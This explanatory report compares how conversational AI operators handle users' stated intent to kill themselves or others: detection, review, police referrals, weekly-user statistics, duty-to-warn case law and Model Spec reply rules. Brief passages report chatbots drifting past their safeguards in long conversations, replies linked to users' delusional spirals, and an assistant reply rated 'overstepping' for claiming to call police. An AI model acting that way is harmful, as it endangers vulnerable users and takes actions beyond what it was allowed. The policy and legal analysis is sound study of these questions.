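# How conversational AI handles stated intent to harm oneself and stated intent to harm others

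## The two kinds of statement and what usually follows each

Hundreds of millions of people use conversational AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini every week, and some of them write that they intend to kill themselves or somebody else. The company that runs the assistant, its operator, can read, restrict or report the conversation. Operators mostly handle the two kinds of statement differently. A user who may hurt themselves gets sympathy and the number of a crisis line (the self-harm route). If a user may hurt another person, company staff may read the conversation and close the account, and in a few cases they call the police (the violence route).

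In an invented example, two adults in the same city each send a message on the same Thursday night. One writes, "I've made up my mind. I'm going to end my life this weekend." The other writes, "I've made up my mind. I'm going to kill my brother-in-law this weekend." Both messages state a decision and a rough time but no method. Any difference in the treatment of the two users is therefore due to who is in danger.

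### Ideation, intent and plan

Ideation means thinking about an act, intent means meaning to do it, and a plan means having worked out how and when. The three words mark rising levels of seriousness and apply to violence as well as suicide. Someone who writes "some days I wish I wouldn't wake up" has expressed only ideation, and the same goes for an employee who daydreams about hitting a manager. Both of the invented messages express intent and part of a plan, since each names the weekend but no means.

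Clinicians use a finer scale for suicide. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes a range from passive ideation (wishing to be dead without meaning to act) through active ideation, planning, intent and preparation to an attempt. The primer places planning before intent, and a person can work out how to do something without having decided to do it, so the order of the upper levels is less firm than a simpler scale suggests. People also move towards crisis and back again, sometimes within one conversation, so an operator's assessment of a message can be out of date an hour later.

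Clinicians distinguish suicidal behavior from non-suicidal self-injury, in which people hurt themselves without any wish to die, for example to relieve acute emotional pain. But Saltz and Leibowicz point out that the two often occur in the same person over time, and that past self-injury is among the most reliable signs of later suicide risk. Operators tend to group them together. Anthropic runs a single "suicide and self-harm classifier" (a model that sorts text into categories), and Meta's safety model has one category for both. These systems may therefore flag a user who injures themselves to cope in the same way as a user who has decided to die, although the two need different help.

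### The two routes, stage by stage

OpenAI has published accounts of how ChatGPT handles both kinds of statement, which makes it a convenient example. Automated detection comes first. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the tools that search for possible violence: classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. For self-harm, classifiers also check ChatGPT's own replies and block those that break its safety training.

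Messages as blunt as the two invented ones should be easy to catch. Intent that builds up slowly is harder, because a question can look harmless unless it is read alongside what the user wrote last week. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one method for both kinds of intent. A model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can draw on in later conversations for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests on simulated high-risk conversations, safe responses within long single conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across separate conversations, they improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others on the model that was then ChatGPT's default. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, so outsiders can't tell from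 these gains which kind of statement ChatGPT now handles better.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to respond to both kinds of statement by refusing harmful instructions, calming the situation and steering the user towards support. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), when a user expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT acknowledges their feelings and refers them to the 988 crisis line in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom, or an international directory of helplines. The company admitted that ChatGPT may name a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

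Other operators' policies vary. Saltz and Leibowicz surveyed public policies as of February 2026 and found that Claude displays a crisis banner when its classifier detects risk, while Gemini may redirect the user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. They found no public policy on self-harm from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

The user who threatens the brother-in-law may find the conversation cut short. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) describes two of the measures OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. Returning to the subject all evening would probably count as fixation, though a single sentence about a brother-in-law might not.

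The routes separate at human review. When an automated system flags possible violence, trained staff read the message, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's past behaviour. According to OpenAI, they can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules, or pass the case on for closer review. If they find an offence that warrants a ban, OpenAI disables the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones, though the user can appeal. A small number of cases are investigated further. Staff then use structured criteria to assess the overall risk, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases.

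Human review may be slow. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to work through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. If that is right, a reviewer might not open the message about the brother-in-law until after the weekend.

OpenAI's 2025 statement mentions no human reviewer for suicidal adults. Saltz and Leibowicz note that human teams may in some cases review imminent threats to oneself, but they don't say which companies do this or how often. On ChatGPT, however, if a parent has linked an account to a teenager's, software and trained reviewers look for signs of acute distress in the teenager. OpenAI may then alert the parent, sharing only what the parent needs to keep the teenager safe.

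The last stage is action outside the company. OpenAI stated its policy on 26 August 2025, in the same statement that describes the crisis lines. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* reports that the statement came just after a teenager's suicide for which the parents held ChatGPT partly responsible. If reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI may refer the case to law enforcement. OpenAI said it was "currently not referring self-harm cases", in order "to respect people's privacy", because exchanges with ChatGPT are uniquely private.

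That reason is incomplete. The two invented messages came from equally private conversations, so the difference must also rest on something else, presumably that the brother-in-law is in danger and doesn't know it. The word "currently" also indicates that the rule is a policy OpenAI could change. heise online inferred that the company must at least be aware of the self-harm conversations it does not report. The outlet asked OpenAI whether it scans every conversation, including those of paying customers, and had received no answer by publication. It also raised the question of which police force would receive a report, the one where the user lives or the one where OpenAI has its headquarters.

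The same split appears elsewhere in the industry. In their 2026 primer, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed self-harm cases to the police or connected the user directly to human support, rather than just giving out a phone number. But Anthropic, like OpenAI, has reported a user to the police over violent statements. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) covers the case of a Florida woman who faces a second-degree felony charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas.

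For an adult who uses ChatGPT, the two routes compare as follows.

| Stage | Self-harm route | Violence route |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | Sympathy, refusal of instructions, a crisis line | Refusal of instructions, de-escalation; ChatGPT may end the chat |
| Reviewer | OpenAI's 2025 statement mentions none | Trained staff, then a deeper investigation in a few cases |
| Person told | Not the police; OpenAI announced an optional trusted contact in April 2026 | The police, if the risk is imminent and credible |
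| Account penalty | None described for a user in distress | A pause or a ban, with a right of appeal against bans |

### How many people send such messages

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates that in any one week about 0.15% of active users write something that points explicitly to a possible plan or intent to kill themselves. The post gives no headcount, but ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced 800 million weekly users earlier that month. At that size, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

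In the same post, OpenAI also says that around 0.05% of messages "contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent". This figure includes ideation and implicit signs, whereas the 0.15% figure includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, so one cannot be converted into the other. Going by OpenAI's wording, neither figure covers people who injure themselves without wanting to die.

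OpenAI called the estimate an initial analysis that might change materially as its methods improved, because small differences in measurement matter a great deal when cases are rare. Its system can't catch a useful share of the real cases without some false alarms. The company compared this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI did not say whether it had corrected the 0.15% for such errors. The 1.2 million is best read as an order of magnitude. It is also a weekly count, so multiplying it by 52 to get a yearly total would count the same people repeatedly.

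No comparable public figure seems to exist for intent to harm others. The October 2025 post gives separate estimates for possible psychosis or mania (0.07% of weekly users) and for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT (0.15%), but none for violence. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports other figures for the first half of 2026, including 126,597 child-safety reports and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data. Governments initiate those requests, whereas a referral is a report that the operator makes without being asked.

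The closest available figure covers referrals to law enforcement, the last step in handling threats of violence. OpenAI disclosed that it made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, but did not say how many users or conversations they came from, which countries were involved, or how the total compared with earlier quarters (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It also did not say how many chats it ended or how many accounts it paused or banned (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*).

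Two hundred referrals in a quarter is about 15 a week. These are only the cases that passed every later stage of review, whereas the 1.2 million are all the people whose conversations show warning signs, so comparing the two figures can't show that violent users are rare. If one user in 100,000 wrote each week of intending to kill someone, that would be 8,000 of 800 million users, and 15 referrals would cover roughly one in 500 of them. That rate is made up, but OpenAI has published nothing that would show whether it is ten times too high or ten times too low. The company has promised a first Community Safety Report for early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. According to Rijo, it has not committed to particular measures, so the report may or may not include the actual rate.

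### The decisions an operator faces

When a user states an intent to harm themselves or someone else, the operator has to settle a series of questions, and the earlier answers limit the later ones. Does it have a duty to protect anyone, as a psychotherapist does, and if so, does that duty cover the user or only the person the user threatens? What should the assistant say immediately? How serious is the statement, and can software or a reviewer judge that from text alone? If the user may be suicidal, should anyone else be told, such as a parent, a friend or an emergency service? If the user may attack somebody, does the case meet the referral threshold, the test for going to the police? Some users will state both intentions at once, or move from one to the other, and the operator then needs to know which procedure applies. It must also decide how much of everyone else's privacy to give up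 to find these few people, and whether it can justify treating the two kinds of statement differently. Lawmakers and courts have begun to answer some of these questions, so the operator also has to work out which choices are still its own.

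## The duty to warn, and why it covers other people more than the patient

California's courts were among the first to decide whom a professional must protect after hearing a threat. In two cases in the 1970s, they ruled that a therapist must take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient threatens to kill, but need not warn a suicidal patient's family. OpenAI's policy on police referrals makes a similar distinction between harm to others and harm to oneself. But the rulings depend on the therapist treating the patient, and an AI operator doesn't treat its users, so the cases support this distinction less well than they first seem to.

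### Tarasoff: from a warning to reasonable care

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but the staff could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar should be committed to a mental hospital for observation, and Moore wrote to the campus police for help. Officers took Poddar into custody, found him rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. The head of psychiatry then asked the police to return Moore's letter, told staff to destroy the copies and the therapy notes, and stopped any further attempt to detain Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar killed her on 27 October, shortly after her return.

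These are her parents' allegations, as they appear in the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). The court had to assume they were true because it was deciding only whether the parents could sue.

In its first ruling, in 1974, the court held that a therapist who decides, or ought to decide, that a warning is essential to avert danger from a patient must give it (FindLaw, *Tarasoff v. The Regents of the University of California*). Poddar's relationship with his therapists was enough to create this duty. The court also based the duty on the rule that people who add to a danger must warn those it threatens. Poddar had broken off treatment after the bungled attempt to confine him, so the staff might have made him more dangerous. By the same reasoning, the parents could sue the police.

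The court replaced that opinion in 1976. It changed the duty to warn into a duty to use reasonable care to protect the intended victim, and a warning became one way of meeting it. Depending on the case, a therapist might tell the victim, tell someone likely to pass the message on, notify the police, or take some other step. The claim against the police failed this time because the officers had no special relationship with either Poddar or Tarasoff.

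Moore had told the police about a dangerous man and left the rest to them, which is roughly what an operator does when it makes a referral. The court did not accept that this was necessarily enough. Once the therapists knew that Poddar was free, the parents could argue that reasonable care required a warning to Tarasoff herself. Justice Mosk, who agreed with the result only in part, doubted that the law should require more than a call to the police. Even on his view, the officers had no legal duty to act on the call.

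### Why therapists and not bystanders

The common law doesn't ordinarily require people to control what others do, or to warn those whom others endanger. It makes an exception for people who have a "special relationship" with the dangerous person or the likely victim. Tarasoff had no connection with the hospital, but Poddar was its patient, and the court decided that this was enough. It relied partly on older cases in which courts had held doctors liable to people who caught an infectious disease from a patient after the doctor failed to diagnose it or warn the family.

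The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies objected that therapists can't reliably predict violence, and that their forecasts are wrong more often than right. The court acknowledged the difficulty and required only the skill that other members of the profession ordinarily have. It considered some unnecessary warnings acceptable because other warnings might save lives. It also considered a warning much milder than locking a patient up. That last argument is weaker for an operator whose main outside contact is the police, because police officers can detain the person they hear about.

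The defendants also argued that patients would stop talking openly. The judges agreed that therapy encourages people to voice violent thoughts, that few carry them out, and that therapists should not routinely reveal them. But they wrote, in the opinion's best-known line, that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." A therapist may break a confidence only when necessary to avert danger to others, and must do so discreetly, protecting as much of the patient's privacy as possible.

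### When nobody can name the victim

The Supreme Court of California limited the duty four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). The county had released a juvenile offender on temporary leave to his mother's home, knowing he had said he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood but had not said which one. Within a day he murdered a boy who lived a few doors away. The boy's parents argued that the county should have warned the police, the neighbours or the offender's mother, but they lost by five votes to two.

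The majority reasoned that a duty to warn arises from a threat to a specific, identifiable victim. Tarasoff could have acted on a warning, but warning the parents of every small child in the area would have added little to their usual reasons for caution. California supervised about 315,000 people on probation in 1977, and the judges thought there would be too many general warnings about the violent ones for anyone to heed. They also saw little use in telling the police, who would have no duty to respond.

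The majority also borrowed a calculation from a law review that illustrates the false-alarm problem OpenAI compared to disease screening. Suppose that one person in 1,000 will kill, and that a test correctly classifies 95% of killers and 95% of everyone else. Among 100,000 people, it will catch 95 of the 100 killers but also flag 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless people. Only 95 of the 5,090 people flagged are dangerous, so the test's positive predictive value (the share of flagged cases that are true cases) is about 1.9%. An operator would probably have an even higher share of false alarms, because far fewer than one in 1,000 of its users will kill anyone.

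Justice Tobriner, who had written the *Tarasoff* opinion, dissented. He noted that the calculation was about confining people, which nobody had proposed. He thought the duty extended to every foreseeable victim, and that whether anyone could identify the victim affected only which precaution was reasonable. Even if the county couldn't usefully warn a whole neighbourhood, it could have told the mother, who might have watched her son more closely.

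The legislature narrowed the therapist's duty further in 1985. Section 43.92 of California's Civil Code makes therapists liable for failing to protect others only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist who then makes reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police has met the duty. Under this rule, Moore's contact with the campus police alone would not have been a complete defence. But the section removed the liability that had worried Mosk, for dangers a therapist should have predicted and didn't.

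A California appeal court later decided who could communicate the threat. Horty Springer's *Ewing v. Northridge Hosp. Med. Ctr* describes a patient who told his parents that he was suicidal and wanted to kill his former girlfriend's new boyfriend. His parents took him to hospital, where a social worker evaluated him, and two days later he killed the man and then himself. According to the therapy website GoodTherapy, the court held that a threat passed on by a close relative counts the same as one from the patient, provided that the clinician actually believed the patient posed a serious risk to an identifiable person. If a court applied the same rule to operators, an email from a user's mother reporting a threat could matter as much as the user's own messages.

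The invented message about killing a brother-in-law would probably meet the California test if a patient said it to a therapist. It states a serious threat and narrows the possible victims to one man or a few. "I'm going to kill someone this weekend" would probably not meet the test, although the speaker might be just as dangerous.

### The suicidal patient

Tammy Bellah killed herself in April 1973 while under the care of Daniel Greenson, a psychiatrist in Berkeley. He had concluded that she was disposed to suicide and recorded this in his notes. Her parents, who were spending the academic year in New Jersey, sued him for failing to prevent her death and for failing to tell them how serious her condition was. Her mother, Melanie Bellah, was one of the family's lawyers, and the same name appears among those who filed in support of the Tarasoffs.

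In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), the California Court of Appeal refused to extend *Tarasoff* to suicide. It said the *Tarasoff* court had required disclosure only to avert danger to others, and had otherwise insisted on confidentiality. It added that a duty to reveal even vague signs of suicidal tendencies "could well inhibit psychiatric treatment".

The fear of discouraging treatment can't explain the difference by itself. A violent patient who expects a call to the police may also keep quiet, and the *Tarasoff* court accepted that risk. For the appeal court, the deciding factor was the public interest in safety from violent assault. Another explanation is that Tarasoff had no protection unless somebody warned her or acted for her, whereas a suicidal patient is already with someone whose job is to help them.

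A psychiatrist does have legal duties to a suicidal patient. The appeal court said that the Bellahs had described an ordinary malpractice claim by alleging that Greenson, their daughter's psychiatrist, knew she was likely to attempt suicide and failed to take suitable precautions. Whether his care was good enough would have been a question for expert witnesses, but there was no trial because the parents had sued too late. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the Supreme Court of California therefore treated the remarks on malpractice as dictum, meaning that the earlier court had not needed them to decide the case. The issue came up directly ten years later in *Kockelman v. Segal* (1998), when the California Court of Appeal reinstated a widow's claim that a trial court had dismissed because her husband was an outpatient.

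Therapists who know that a client is at risk of suicide must take reasonable steps to prevent it. CAMFT, a Californian association of family therapists, points out that no single list of steps suits every client. A psychiatrist might carry out a proper suicide assessment, see the patient more often, check whether they are taking their medication, or arrange a hospital stay. Hospitals have a stricter duty towards patients on a psychiatric ward because staff control the surroundings.

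The law therefore favours other people over the patient only on disclosure. A suicidal patient has a right to competent care, which a threatened stranger does not. An operator that copies the disclosure rule without the duty of care leaves a suicidal user worse off in law than Tammy Bellah was, because the operator contacts nobody and no clinician has to follow up with the user.

The duty towards a suicidal person is much weaker outside treatment. Kenneth Nally, a 24-year-old who had received pastoral counselling at a large Protestant church near Los Angeles, survived a suicide attempt in March 1979. In hospital he told two of the pastors that he was sorry it had failed. They told nobody, assuming that the hospital staff knew about his condition. He killed himself less than three weeks later.

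Nally's parents argued that counsellors who are not therapists must refer a suicidal person to a professional. The Supreme Court of California rejected the argument, holding that knowing someone may die doesn't create a special relationship. The pastors had no control over Nally's surroundings, and he had also seen several doctors and a psychiatrist. The judges feared that a broad duty to refer would stifle voluntary counselling and deter people who thought their disclosures might lead to involuntary commitment.

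An AI assistant is more like the pastors than like Greenson, because it has no licence and no control over where the user is or what is within reach. But the court also gave weight to the counselling being religious, voluntary and unpaid, and a company that sells subscriptions doesn't offer its assistant on those terms.

### What a therapist may disclose

A therapist can lose a lawsuit for staying silent if the law imposes a duty to disclose, whereas a permission only allows the therapist to speak. Under the California cases, therapists' duties differ between violence and suicide, but their permissions to disclose are much more similar.

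The judges in *Tarasoff* quoted section 1024 of California's Evidence Code. It removes the privilege that normally protects therapy conversations if the therapist has reasonable cause to believe that the patient is dangerous "to himself or to the person or property of another" and that disclosure is necessary to prevent the harm. The section only governs what a court can hear as evidence, but the judges took it as a sign of how the legislature had balanced confidentiality against safety.

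The federal health privacy rule covers threats to the patient as well as to other people. Under 45 CFR 164.512(j), a health provider may disclose information if they believe in good faith that doing so is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat to a person or the public. The recipient must be someone who can reasonably do something about the threat, which can include its target. Because "a person" includes the patient, a psychiatrist may call a suicidal patient's sister under the same provision that permits a call to a patient's threatened colleague. The rule binds health providers, insurers and a few related businesses, so it usually doesn't apply to the operator of a general-purpose assistant.

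For a therapist in California, the duty and the Evidence Code exception compare as follows.

| Who or what is in danger | Duty to warn or protect | Exception to privilege |
|---|---|---|
| A reasonably identifiable person | Yes, after a serious threat of violence | Yes |
| Members of the public nobody can identify | No | Yes |
| The patient | A duty of competent care, but none to tell the family | Yes |
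| Property | No | Yes |

Psychiatrists' ethical rules in the 1970s similarly allowed disclosure to protect either "the patient or the community from imminent danger", as the Washington Supreme Court recounts in *Volk v. DeMeerleer*. Clinicians may report suicidal people and use their judgment about when, so an operator that refers only threats against others can't claim to be following a professional ban on such reports.

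### Wider and narrower versions of the duty

*Tarasoff* was binding only in California. According to SMI Adviser, a service for clinicians who treat serious mental illness, other states then made their own rules through statutes and court decisions. Washington now has one of the broadest of these rules.

Jan DeMeerleer saw the psychiatrist Howard Ashby for nine years and spoke at times of killing himself and of killing others. In 2005 he took loaded guns to the place where someone had vandalised his truck and waited for the culprits to return. His mother told Ashby that his thoughts had moved from suicide to homicide. At their last appointment, in April 2010, DeMeerleer mentioned intrusive suicidal thoughts but said he wouldn't act on them, and Ashby continued his medication. In July, after his former fiancée, Rebecca Schiering, ended their relationship, he killed her and her nine-year-old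 son Philip, tried to kill another of her sons, and then killed himself. He had never named any of them to Ashby as a target.

The claim against Ashby would almost certainly have failed under California's rule, but the Washington Supreme Court allowed it to proceed in December 2016. The court held that once a therapist and an outpatient have a "definite, established, and continuing" relationship, the therapist must act with reasonable care to protect anyone the patient might foreseeably endanger. It left a jury to decide whether Ashby could have foreseen the attack, and did not itself find him negligent. It dismissed the family's separate malpractice claims because Schiering and her children had not been his patients.

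The family's expert, the forensic psychiatrist James Knoll, criticised Ashby for relying on what DeMeerleer chose to report about his suicidal thoughts. Knoll said that suicidal patients often reveal homicidal thoughts when a clinician questions them further, so a proper suicide assessment might have uncovered the danger to Schiering. This was one side's evidence, which no jury had yet weighed. If Knoll was right, the care owed to a suicidal patient can also protect people the patient has never mentioned.

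The decision alarmed clinicians. Physicians Insurance's *Guidance on New Duty to Warn or Protect Standards* (2017), written with the state's hospital and medical associations, advised them that outside involuntary commitment they now had to consider "foreseeable" victims, not just identifiable ones. NWSidebar's *Mental Health Professionals Now Subject to Expanding Tort Liability* (2017) warned that the decision might do lasting damage to the profession. The judges had cited 1984 research that found *Tarasoff* had neither discouraged therapists from treating dangerous patients nor increased involuntary commitment. That research concerned an older and, by then, narrower duty in California, so it offers only limited reassurance about Washington's duty. Psychiatric News' *Court Expands Tarasoff Duties in Washington State* notes that the ruling applies only to clinicians in that state.

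Canada's leading case, *Jones v. Smith* (1999), better known as *Smith v. Jones*, allowed a psychiatrist to warn the authorities but did not require him to. A man facing trial for sexually assaulting a sex worker in Vancouver saw the psychiatrist at his lawyer's request and described detailed plans to murder other sex workers. The psychiatrist thought him dangerous, learned that the sentencing judge would not hear this opinion, and asked a court for permission to disclose it. The trial judge ordered him to tell the police and prosecutors. The appeal court made disclosure optional, and six of the nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada upheld that result.

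The majority set out three factors. *Clarity* means that the risk is to an identifiable person or group, *seriousness* means that the harm would be death or serious bodily injury, and *imminence* means that the harm is near. Serious psychological harm can count as bodily harm, but a plan for a non-violent crime isn't enough. A court may weigh the factors differently from case to case, and disclosure must be limited to what public safety requires. The three dissenting judges accepted the need for a warning, but would have released only the psychiatrist's opinion and not the man's confession.

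Sex workers in one district of Vancouver were an identifiable group under this test, whereas young children in one neighbourhood were not identifiable victims in *Thompson*. The Canadian court was deciding whether a lawyer's privilege could be broken, while *Thompson* concerned a county's liability, and a court can reasonably permit disclosure more readily than it imposes liability. The Canadian test also covers only danger to other people. Renke's *Secrets and Lives* describes the exception as covering a client who endangers "an innocent third party".

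OpenAI's policy on referring imminent threats of serious physical harm to others uses two of the Canadian factors almost word for word. It also permits referral without requiring it, since the company says it "may" refer such cases.

Texas has no such duty to warn. In *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999), its Supreme Court refused to hold a psychiatrist liable to the widow of a man whose stepson had talked in treatment about killing him and later did. State law allowed the psychiatrist to tell medical staff or the police about a probable imminent injury to the patient or others, but the court declined to require it. While a therapist normally has to learn only one state's rules, an operator has users in every state and may not know which one a user is writing from.

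### What an operator lacks

Poddar's therapists had examined him, and two colleagues agreed with Moore that he needed to go to hospital. Knoll faulted Ashby for not asking enough questions. An assistant can also ask questions, and at any hour, but it can't see that a patient is agitated or smell alcohol on them, and neither can the staff who later read the conversation. No licensed clinician is accountable for the assistant's conclusions.

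Ashby also had nine years of notes, a record of earlier diagnoses and letters from the patient's then-wife. An operator may have a long record of its own, and some people probably tell ChatGPT things they would hide from a psychiatrist. But that record comes entirely from the user. Nobody has checked it against a medical file or a relative's description, some of it may be fiction, and more than one person may use the account.

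A more basic problem is that the operator may not know who the people involved are. Moore knew who Poddar was and could find out whom he was threatening. For the man who threatens his brother-in-law, an operator may have an email address, a payment record and an approximate location. None of these gives the brother-in-law's name, so the operator usually can't warn the victim, which is what the *Tarasoff* court most wanted. It has to ask the police to identify both men. In the suicidal user's case, it would also have to find the right relative or friend, unless the user had already chosen one.

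Finally, an operator has no treatment relationship with the user, and without a special relationship, nobody ordinarily has to control or warn anyone. Washington's court required a definite and continuing relationship, which a person who has confided in an assistant every night for a year might claim to have, but it also relied on the therapist's professional knowledge and ability to reduce the danger. A better argument for holding operators responsible may be that people who make a danger worse must help to prevent the harm. California's judges used this argument in 1974 and left it out in 1976. It would depend on what the assistant had told the user, which is also at issue in lawsuits against AI companies.

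## What the assistant should say, and what assistants do say

The assistant replies within seconds, before a reviewer could read the message, and its reply may be the only response a suicidal adult on ChatGPT gets. Operators therefore write rules for the reply in advance, and researchers have begun to check what chatbots say in practice.

### The written rules

The Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) guidelines for how its models should behave, covers both kinds of statement. It gives sample messages with possible replies and marks each reply as compliant or as a violation. The quotations below come from the edition of 27 October 2025. OpenAI revised the document on 18 August 2026, but the rules on suicide and violence are probably much the same, since OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list some small edits and changes on other subjects, such as teenagers' relationships with the assistant and handling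 false premises.

With a suicidal user, the assistant should acknowledge the person's feelings, withhold information about methods, and give crisis resources, ideally local ones. It should help the person feel heard rather than try to fix the problem. It shouldn't diagnose them or offer unrealistic reassurance, and it should "never change or quit the conversation". In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they have let everyone down again and might kill themselves. The approved reply is sympathetic, suggests talking to a friend, relative or counsellor, and gives the 988 line and a text service. OpenAI marks three other replies as violations. One tells the user to be positive, and another changes the subject. The third briskly reminds the user that the assistant isn't a therapist, then gives the crisis line's number without any sympathy.

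For violence, the sample message is "I want to shoot someone." The approved reply offers help and suggests that a user who feels angry or overwhelmed talk to someone they trust or to a professional. A reply that offers advice on getting a gun is a violation, but OpenAI lists a bare "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" under "minor issues". If the assistant gave a curt refusal to both users in the invented example, OpenAI would probably consider it a serious failure with the suicidal user and a minor one with the user threatening a brother-in-law.

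Under both sets of rules, the assistant refuses practical help, avoids lecturing, and directs the user to people outside the chat. OpenAI gives the bans on enabling self-harm and on helping with crimes its highest rank, "Root". Its advice on supportive conversation, including the rule against quitting, has the lower rank of "User".

The two cases differ more when the user's meaning is unclear. If a request might or might not be part of a crime, the assistant should normally assume good intentions and answer. It must not question the user about their intent to decide whether to refuse. It should give the formula for the volume of a spherical bomb to a user who poses it as a geometry problem, but not to one who asks for help building the bomb, because OpenAI thinks helping would implicitly endorse the plan. With self-harm, the assistant should respond to strong hints as it would to stated intent.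 If a user has lost a job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy a potentially dangerous item, the assistant should express concern and give a crisis line, not the name of a shop.

This difference is partly reasonable. Giving someone a crisis line they don't need does very little harm, but a user wrongly suspected of planning a crime loses an answer they had a right to and may feel accused. The reasoning is weaker in the brother-in-law case, because asking an angry user a sympathetic question does no more harm than asking a despairing user one.

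Both sets of sample replies contain few questions. Crisis hotlines and volunteers use QPR (Question, Persuade, Refer), which Saltz and Leibowicz describe as emergency first aid for suicide. It trains ordinary people as "gatekeepers", who ask whether someone is thinking of hurting themselves and whether they have a plan, persuade them to accept help, and refer them to it. One of the people consulted for the primer asked whether chatbots could act as gatekeepers. The sample replies to suicidal users in OpenAI's Model Spec include persuasion and referral, but neither of the two questions. The reply to the user who wants to shoot someone doesn't include a question about who the target is or whether that person is nearby. If an assistant doesn't ask, it and any staff who later read the conversation learn only what the user volunteers.

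The assistant isn't supposed to call for help itself either. In another sample, a user is frightened of a stranger outside the house, and OpenAI marks a reply that claims to be contacting the police as "overstepping". The company's staff therefore decide whether to contact the police about a violent user.

OpenAI has separate principles for users under 18. Its *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* lists subjects that need extra care, including self-harm and suicide, dangerous activities and substances, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. The list doesn't name violence against other people, although it isn't exhaustive.

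### The changes of October 2026

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced stricter rules on violence that would begin taking effect within weeks. Reuters reported that the move came amid growing scrutiny of AI companies' role in detecting threats of harm.

Some of the new limits apply to everyone. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that ChatGPT will give less detail about past attacks and the people who carried them out, even if that detail is available elsewhere online. It won't reconstruct an attack or compare in detail how much harm different attacks caused. Users can still ask how an attack affected the victims and their community, and how to spot warning signs.

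OpenAI said these limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". This is a change from April, when OpenAI said in its statement on community safety that it aimed to allow neutral questions about violence for historical, educational or preventive purposes, and to leave out only the operational detail. A historian with a good reason will now get less than before. OpenAI has in effect decided that ChatGPT can't reliably distinguish the historian from someone studying an attack to copy it.

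If a user's recent chats contain warning signs of possible violence, ChatGPT will also be more cautious with any information that someone could misuse. The announcement doesn't define a warning sign, as Bot Mutiny points out, and OpenAI said it was still working on how to recognise such signs reliably. A user might therefore get a less detailed answer to a chemistry question because of an angry message the week before, without knowing why.

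Constantin notes that the same announcement introduced the automatic chat endings and account pauses for users who fixate on violence, including the idea of seriously hurting someone else. The fixation rule covers harm to others, so it doesn't directly contradict the rule against quitting a conversation about suicide. But some people intend both suicide and harm to others, and for them the two rules conflict.

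Teenagers get the tightest limits. ChatGPT will withhold practical information about weapons and security systems from them even when there is no sign of violent intent. To identify teenagers, OpenAI uses software that estimates age from behaviour and other signals. Adults mistaken for teenagers can prove their age through an outside company, Persona. OpenAI gave no figures on how often this happens. Since July, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence. OpenAI was still working on a similar alert for when it pauses an account.

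### What chatbots said to people in crisis

The most direct comparison of replies to suicidal and violent statements comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses the chat histories of 19 people who said, or whose relatives said, that a chatbot had damaged their mental health. Some answered a public survey and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. The histories contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and all 19 showed signs of delusional thinking. Some users believed that they had made a scientific breakthrough, or that the chatbot was conscious.

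The researchers could not read every message, so they wrote 28 definitions, such as "the user expresses suicidal thoughts", and had a Google model label the messages. Two researchers then read each message that the model had labelled as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 labelled suicidal (85%), including some about self-harm, but only 82 of the 133 labelled violent (62%). The researchers say it is hard to separate roleplay from sincere statements, which may explain part of the gap. If operators' classifiers have the same weakness, their violence flags are wrong more often than their suicide flags, and a user flagged for violence can lose an account or get a visit from the police.

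The researchers then looked at how the chatbot responded to the confirmed messages.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal or self-harm thoughts (69 messages) | After violent thoughts (82 messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
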